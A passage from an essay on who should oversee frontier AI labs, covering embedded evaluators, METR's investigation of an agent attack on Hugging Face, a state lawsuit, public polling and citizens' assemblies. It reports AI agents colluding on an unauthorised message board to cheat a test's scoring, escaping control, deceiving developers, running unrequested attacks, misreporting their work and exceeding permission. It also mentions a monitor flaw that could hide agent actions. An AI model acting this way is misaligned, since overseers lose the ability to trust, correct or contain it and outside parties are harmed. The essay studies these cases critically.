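Other disclosures have been slow too. AI companies often revealed their agents' breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to a Reuters report in Hindustan Times, *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. On 16 September OpenAI promised to lean towards disclosure "even when significance is uncertain". This is the right rule, because people outside the company may be best placed to judge whether an incident matters.

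### Embedded evaluators

An evaluator working inside the lab might have heard about the Medicare breach in August. In September Amodei pledged to give outside evaluators access close to an employee's, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

By 15 October, six METR employees had laptops and desks at Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they could use internal systems roughly as the company's risk assessment teams do. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly without revealing the redacted material. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also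 encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues.

The right to publish on *practices* matters most, because it lets METR write about how the company behaves. But even a risk assessment team doesn't see everything the chief executive sees, such as privileged legal advice, which may include his reasons for refusing to negotiate a pause. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's assessment of biological and chemical risks, needs permission to publish.

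OpenAI had already tried a smaller arrangement. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. An escort accompanied them, and their OpenAI devices never left the building.

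The evaluators found several weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions, so readers can't tell how much is missing.

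On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's team of six will spend four months studying whether models might secretly work against their developers. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may at least say when OpenAI has refused.

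Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the projects but thinks they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators have no access to Slack, where much of the company's daily discussion happens, and none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work. The three researchers OpenAI fired in October object that the terms make it easy for the company to hide what it wants. They have a dispute with OpenAI, but readers can check their complaint against the published terms.

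### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

METR and Redwood's investigation after the July attack is the best example of what outsiders can learn with a lab's cooperation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days at OpenAI over three visits. The investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had left for one another.

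They established that about 1,200 agents had shared an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how their test was scored, so that they could cheat, and less to steal the answers. Hugging Face could not have learned this from its own records. OpenAI could have announced it alone, but fewer people would have believed it.

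The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught several errors, expect that they missed others, and cannot rule out that the model misled them. An official with a court order and the same six days would have had the same problem, so it doesn't come from OpenAI's terms.

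OpenAI's terms limited what the investigators could learn about its leadership. The company set the period under review as 26 June to 13 July, slightly longer than Fortune's account suggested, and the investigators concentrated on the last week. The terms excluded earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. The investigators could explain what the agents did after OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, but could not judge whether resuming was responsible.

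OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from the redactions they point out, nothing important to their conclusions was missing. They also admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, although they stand by their findings. The admission makes the report more trustworthy, but it also shows that an evaluator who hopes for another invitation isn't entirely independent.

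### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the same attack on 16 November 2026, the day the company announced its four evaluators. He did not need OpenAI's consent, and his suit covers the company's conduct as well as its models. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he blames an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". He also alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping.

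This is about as direct a judgement of a lab's leadership as any regulator has made, but no court has tested it. The suit relies on California's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, so a judge could rule against OpenAI for running a dangerous test environment without deciding what its executives cared about. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had investigated openly and that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major lab has found.

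Bonta, California's attorney general, opened his investigation and issued a subpoena in September. He says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times but would not give details, and that it sent mostly public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is accurate, three invited researchers got far more evidence in August than Bonta got by subpoena in the autumn. But OpenAI chose what the researchers could investigate, whereas Bonta can ask about the May warning, and the company will have to answer if a judge sides with him.

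### How they compare with insiders

| | Insiders | Outside evaluators | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Continuous, but mostly to their own area | Whatever the lab agrees to show | Whatever the law lets them demand |
| Expertise | Deep knowledge of their own models | Strong on testing, in small teams | Strong in a few institutes, thin in most offices |
| Independence | Paid by the lab, often in shares | Need the lab's cooperation | Exposed to lobbying and politics |
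| Speed | Can notice a problem the same day | Days to months | Months to years |
| Power to compel | None | None | Subpoenas, fines and court orders |

Evaluators are quick partly because labs give them little time. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the figures that companies and testers have published. Britain's AI Security Institute got an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before the model's launch in September 2025, and SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Testers may be able to find a dangerous ability in a week, but that is hardly enough time to show that a model has none.

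Outside evaluators also need enough people. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell said of METR's team, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the examiners that regulators keep inside large banks, but Krell pointed out that banks get whole teams with decades of practice. He sells security services, but the difference in size supports his point, since Anthropic has thousands of employees.

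### Evaluators who need the lab's consent

A lab that dislikes an evaluator can stop inviting it. Companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* could withdraw at any point, and METR let them remove non-public details, usually without telling readers. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR (2026) published about GPT-5.6 Sol in June. For the November projects, OpenAI can often approve the evaluators' team members and choose which of its staff they speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

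Evaluators and lab staff also know each other. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, and safety researchers move between labs and nonprofits. Friends may be reluctant to embarrass each other. The experiments on auditors suggest that evaluators can be biased even when they are sincere.

METR removes one source of bias by refusing payment from the companies it assesses, although it accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing credits for the Hugging Face investigation. It can afford to refuse because other funders committed around $71 million in six months, according to its August announcement. Personal ties to labs are also useful, since a former lab researcher knows which files to ask for. A lab that expels a well-known evaluator after a critical report will have to explain why, at least if people know the evaluator was there.

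Changing the terms of evaluation would help more than improving the intentions of those involved. An evaluator would have less reason to please a lab if the lab had to accept somebody else's choice of evaluator and could not end the visit early. METR's rights at Anthropic are a step towards this, but Anthropic granted them and can presumably withdraw them. Only a law could make them secure, which means relying on legislators and regulators who have problems of their own.

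### Capture and political misuse

A regulator is *captured* when it comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. This can happen without bribery, since officials may depend on companies for information, hope to work for them later, or answer to politicians who need the industry's money. The US Federal Aviation Administration left much of the work of certifying the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, partly because they knew the aircraft best. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI regulator that needs a lab to explain the lab's test results could come to rely on it in the same way.

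California has a financial reason to be lenient with AI companies. Those in the state attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and this helped turn the state's deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI anyway. The industry also spends heavily on elections, though Transformer's *A deal not worth making* notes there is only weak evidence that a similar campaign by cryptocurrency companies changed any election results.

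Regulators can also be too eager to intervene. Officials may have had good security reasons for making Anthropic suspend its best models in June 2026. But the Pentagon had already banned the company's products that February, so outsiders can't easily tell whether officials ordered the suspension for safety or in revenge.

Bonta is an elected official too, and suing an unpopular company can win votes. In September he said his office was examining both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, but he has sued only OpenAI. The Hugging Face attack was unusually serious, which may fully explain why he sued one company and not the other.

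Laws can reduce both dangers. A technical body could publish its findings while someone else decides whether to block the model, so that politicians who ignore or invent a warning have to do it openly. Courts can require reasons for the decision. Having several regulators also helps, because a lab that has won over regulators in Washington still has to deal with those in Brussels and Sacramento. But these protections take time, and a judge who needs two months to review an emergency order may rule too late. Emergency powers could take effect immediately and expire within weeks unless a court renews them. This would limit what a hostile president could do while still protecting the public before the court rules.

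### Why outsiders still need insiders

Even with more power and better access, an investigator would still need to know where to look. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic in 2025, it relied on internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. During the Hugging Face investigation, several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had been making improvised message boards since at least May. One also mentioned that the company had trained agents to cooperate in some situations, which might explain part of what happened. The investigators could not look into this training because it was out of scope, but without the researcher they might not have known about it.

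Regulators may also need insiders to tell them what to ask for. A subpoena has to describe the material being demanded, and a lawyer who has never heard of a particular test can't demand its results by name. The AI Office's whistleblower channel can supply leads, and Bonta's complaint quotes a warning from current and former OpenAI employees.

Insiders can point evaluators to evidence they might otherwise miss, even if the insiders' own judgement is poor. Ruth, the researcher who found a worrying test report in a shared folder, may be wrong about what it means and biased against her managers. An embedded evaluator might have access to the same folder but never open it, because it is one of thousands. If Ruth mentions the report, the evaluator can read it, talk to the testers and find out who else received it, without having to rely on her word.

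Her tip could also help the evaluator learn about the company's leadership, not just the model. The evaluator might find that the release manager saw the full report and shipped the model unchanged. METR's terms at Anthropic would let it publish such a finding about how the company makes decisions. But a lab that decides which staff may talk to evaluators controls much of what they will find. At OpenAI, Ruth might not be among the staff they may interview, and after the October firings she might hesitate to approach them.

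## The public as judge

Suppose an outside evaluator reads the report that Ruth found and establishes that the model turns off its records in one run out of ten. Someone still has to decide whether that is too many. Ruth, the evaluator and the lab's executives know more about the model than almost anyone else. Plato wanted philosophers to rule, and philosophers have argued since then about whether the people who know the most should decide.

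### Whether knowledge confers authority

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund agrees with Plato that political questions can have right answers and that some people know those answers better than others, but he denies that this entitles those people to rule. His reply to anyone who claims power because of expertise is, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Similarly, a doctor who knows that a patient needs an operation still needs the patient's consent.

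Estlund thinks power over people needs a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view. Handing power to a chosen group of experts fails this test, because people can reasonably doubt that the group is as wise as it claims. John Stuart Mill wanted to give educated people extra votes, but Estlund replies that they may share hidden biases that outweigh any improvement education makes to their political judgement. He thinks a procedure needs more than fairness, since tossing a coin is fair. In his view, democracy has authority because it tends to do better than chance and because people can accept it without first agreeing on who is wisest.

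Estlund was writing about governments, which claim a right to be obeyed. A lab that releases a model doesn't give orders, but it can expose people to risks they can't refuse, so those people have a similar reason to ask who gave it permission.

Jason Brennan gives the strongest reply in *Against Democracy* (2016). He agrees that knowledge doesn't give anyone the right to rule, but argues that ignorance can disqualify people from power. If a jury convicts a man without listening to the evidence or understanding it, he has good reason to complain, even if the court chose the jurors fairly. Voters' decisions can also deprive people of their property, freedom or lives, so Brennan thinks people have a right to competent decision-makers who act in good faith. One of his proposals is to let everyone vote, but also test their basic political knowledge and collect details such as their age and income.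 Statisticians would then estimate how the same mix of people would have voted if all of them had been well informed. Because the estimate keeps the mix of people the same, it partly answers Estlund's worry about the biases of the educated.

Brennan's argument is a serious problem for anyone who wants the public to decide about frontier models, since most people have never read a safety report. It is a reason to inform voters or to give less weight to uninformed votes, but not to let the company that wants to sell the model decide. The company has a financial stake in the outcome, and a court would dismiss a juror with such a stake however much he knew about the case.

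### What the risks are and which ones to accept

Estlund's and Brennan's views are easier to reconcile if experts establish what the risks are and other people decide which risks are acceptable, and for whose benefit. Insiders are better placed to establish how often a model exceeds its instructions, whether a filter stops it and how long a repair would take. But they have no more say than any other citizen in how much danger other people should accept.

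Suppose that releasing a model now carries a 1% chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people. Waiting three months would halve that chance, but would also delay a medical discovery that would save 20 lives during those months. On average, waiting would prevent five deaths but lead to 20 others, so someone who only adds up harms and benefits would release the model now. Someone else might object to risking the lives of 1,000 people who never agreed to it, especially if the patients who benefit are different people. A researcher could replace these invented numbers with better estimates, but her training doesn't equip her to decide which of the two people is right.

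Insiders' advantage on the facts also has limits. TechRadar's *GPT-6 is here, but what if we just said 'no thanks'* quotes Altman as writing, before the release of GPT-6 Astra, that AI was getting extremely capable and that "no one fully understands the consequences of this". OpenAI may know better than anyone how a model behaves in tests, but teachers, economists and the people who run hospital computers may know more about how it will affect schools, jobs and hospitals.

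### Simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra

Facts and values are hard to separate in the dispute over how GPT-6 Astra behaved in British government tests. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that the model had carried out attacks nobody had asked for. According to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), it invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The Next Web reported that, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, it completed such an attack in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

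The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so perhaps it would have left real targets alone. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's team that looks for such misbehaviour, still found the results concerning, because the model's reasoning was uncertain and it attacked even targets it had described as real. Further tests could narrow this disagreement. In the meantime, somebody has to decide whether to treat the model as dangerous, and the decision depends partly on which mistake would be worse.

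The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't call evidence good enough without some view of how bad it would be to be wrong. For example, we demand much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

The same judgement can be hidden in the number of tests a lab runs. If a model attacks in 1% of runs, testers who try it 300 times have about a 5% chance of seeing no attack (0.99^300). To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 runs without an attack. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". A lab that stops at 300 runs is making a technical choice, but it is also deciding how much risk other people will bear.

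Testers can reduce this problem by publishing the number of runs, the failures and the remaining uncertainty alongside their verdict. People who would set a different limit can then apply it to the same results.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it had shelved the release. The Wall Street Journal reported that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and its accounts of what it had done were not always accurate, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*. It also sometimes continued without asking the user's permission, or relied on external tools when doing so was unsafe, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. It did worse than the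 previous version on two safety evaluations, which The Wall Street Journal did not name, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

The model had improved in one respect, being less "lazy" when a task became difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Mint describes the choice as one between a more persistent model and one that stays within its authority. Customers may want an agent that finishes a job without stopping to ask about every step, but the people whose computers it might break into would rather it stopped and asked. Testers can measure how often the model overstepped, but somebody has to weigh both groups' interests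 to decide what rate is acceptable.

OpenAI seems to have made that decision alone. Jackson, writing for Transformer on 29 September, thought it was probably the right one and gave the company credit for it. But he found it "incredibly worrying" that OpenAI was the one deciding. Some of his reasons are specific to OpenAI, which had repeatedly failed to contain its models and had taken weeks to tell Australian officials about the Medicare breach. Others apply to any lab. Having the best model on the market is worth a lot of money, and some users responded to the delay by promising to switch to Anthropic. Even if OpenAI keeps behaving sensibly, a rival that is behind may release its own model despite similar warnings. Jackson wants governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

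A reader replied under Jackson's article that OpenAI created the model, so only OpenAI can decide not to release it. That seems right, since a company doesn't need the public's permission to keep a product off the market. But releasing a model puts other people at risk, so Jackson's argument is strongest against a decision to release, which OpenAI didn't make. A law could let companies shelve any model and still require someone else's agreement before a release.

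OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The company rated it "critical" for cybersecurity risk and "high" for biological and chemical risk, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). It was also OpenAI's first public model rated "high" for its ability to speed up AI development. In response, the company expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters. To judge that release, an outsider would want to know how the new model did on the two evaluations that had counted against GPT-6.1 Astra, and whether OpenAI had kept the same pass mark.

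### The case for leaving the decision with the company

The conservative site RedState drew a more reassuring lesson. Its article *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* (2026) says that OpenAI tested the model, didn't clear it and gave up a product, so the public never got access. RedState adds that Washington can regulate American companies but not Chinese ones, and that American companies can already volunteer their models for government review. It concedes that there are "obvious questions" about a company that judges wrongly or has lower standards.

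Other arguments for company control are stronger. OpenAI's own staff can compare a model with its predecessor, change the training and test it again, while officials would first have to learn how the tests work. Officials also have an incentive to be too cautious, because they would be blamed for approving a model that causes a disaster, while few people would notice the loss if they held back a useful one. Economists have long made this complaint about drug regulators. A hostile government could also misuse the power to approve or block models, as Anthropic has reason to fear.

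These are good reasons to leave much of the testing with companies and to limit officials' discretion, but weaker reasons to give a company the final word on a release. A company's incentives are skewed in the opposite direction, toward release, because it collects the revenue and may bear only part of the harm when strangers get hurt. One shelved model is also little evidence of how often OpenAI releases models it should have held back. And a model can do harm without being on the market, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

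### What Americans tell pollsters

Two large surveys asked Americans about AI in the last week of September 2026, while OpenAI was deciding what to do with its model. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers trust, rules and the pace of AI development, and El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* gives the rest of that poll's figures on pace. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) presents a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports its earlier survey, from June, which asked likely voters about regulation.

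| Poll | Sample | What it asked about | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 1,202 adults, 24–27 September, margin of error 3.5 points | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | A lot 3%, some 21%, not so much 29%, none at all 45% |
| Quinnipiac | The same | Requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development" | Support 86%, oppose 9% |
| Quinnipiac | The same | What US companies should do about powerful AI systems | Stop until someone can evaluate their safety 30%, slow down 47%, keep the current pace 14%, speed up 5% |
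| AP-NORC | 2,140 adults, 24–28 September, margin of error 2.9 points | The speed of AI development in the US | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, 10–11 June | A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems | Want one 86% |

Poll results depend heavily on how the question is worded. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. A year later, only 30% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted to stop AI development, even though AI agents had attacked real companies in the meantime. This is most likely because Quinnipiac also offered the option of slowing down, and many people who would accept a pause prefer something milder.

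Polls about extinction show a similar gap. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But 33% called the risk of human extinction high in a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The two results are compatible, since people can worry about a risk they think is small.

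The September polls came soon after Coxon's resignation, when people may have been unusually anxious. But Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same share as in March. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, which came before the Hugging Face attack, majorities in both parties already preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation.

Quinnipiac's question about standards is better than most because it mentions a downside. But 69% of its respondents also thought it important to stay ahead of China, and Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) points out that it is unclear how they would rank that against safety. Legislators therefore can't tell from the poll which goal people who want both would put first when the two conflict.

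The polls are good evidence that most Americans want slower development and rules that the companies don't write themselves. These are mostly preferences about acceptable risk, on which the public is entitled to an opinion. But hardly any respondents could have seen a test result or attended a meeting, so their answers aren't evidence of whether GPT-6.1 Astra was dangerous or whether Altman is honest. Nor does the public's low trust in AI executives show whether they deserve to be trusted.

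Americans agree less about who should be in charge. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll of registered voters in which eight in ten favoured a careful approach, but there was little agreement on who should regulate. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should determine how advanced AI develops, people's top choices were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, with AI companies fourth. Many people, then, may be happy to let experts decide as long as the experts don't work for the companies. Estlund could accept this, because the experts' authority would come from the public's choice to rely on them.

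### Elections, hearings and the press

Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that AI would keep evolving and that he could do nothing "to control it" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). He can vote, but that vote has to cover every other issue too. AI was still well down voters' list of priorities in September, so a candidate can win without anyone learning what voters thought of her views on AI. People in other countries can't vote her out, even if an American model harms them.

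Voters need to know what the labs ask politicians for in private and which candidates they pay to support. Voters found out about Anthropic's draft bill only because someone leaked it. In the AP-NORC poll, 21% said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, so some voters may be getting information about AI policy from the labs' own products.

Legislators can go further because they can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, had disclosed thousands of internal documents before she testified to the US Senate in 2021, so senators could ask about the company's own research as well as her opinion of it. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders cited Coxon when he invited senators to a private briefing on AI, according to RedState. A private briefing can protect secrets, but voters can't check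 what their senators heard.

A committee looking into GPT-6.1 Astra would need the names of the two evaluations, the scores, the pass mark and the messages in which executives discussed them. Like a regulator, it might need an employee to tell it what to ask for.

Reporters can't compel anyone to talk, but they can publish within hours and protect their sources. The public first learned about the shelved release from the Wall Street Journal, which interviewed Jain. That interview gave readers OpenAI's reasons but too little detail to check them. To provide that detail, reporters need documents and several sources who know about the tests first-hand.

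### Citizens' assemblies

A *citizens' assembly* is a group of people, chosen at random to resemble the population, who study a question before making recommendations. Ireland set one up in 2016 with 99 citizens and a judge as chair. The members spent five weekends on abortion, hearing from doctors, lawyers, campaigners on both sides and women affected by the law. They recommended making abortion much more widely available.

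An assembly partly meets Brennan's objection, because its members learn about the subject before they vote. It suits questions about acceptable risk particularly well. Members can decide whether an agent should need permission to enter somebody else's computer system, or how much evidence of safety a lab must produce before a release, without knowing how to train a model. But they need someone to tell them how often models overstep, how much asking permission slows the models down, and how uncertain those figures are.

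Most of those figures would have to come from the labs, so a lab could steer an assembly by choosing what to show it. The organisers could reduce this danger by having outside evaluators check the figures and by calling insiders who disagree. Some evidence would include trade secrets, but courts already let jurors hear them under confidentiality rules.

Whoever writes the question also has a lot of influence. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for how a chatbot should behave, then trained a model on the results. The participants had some influence over a chatbot's manners and values, but Anthropic didn't ask them whether it should build a more powerful one.

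Estlund's challenge applies to an assembly too. After 99 people have spent five weekends studying AI, they know more than their neighbours, but the neighbours could still reasonably ask what makes *them* boss. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that citizens who took no part in the discussion have no good reason to defer to it blindly. Ireland avoided this problem by treating the assembly's conclusions as advice. A parliamentary committee examined them, and in May 2018 the government held a referendum in which 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban.
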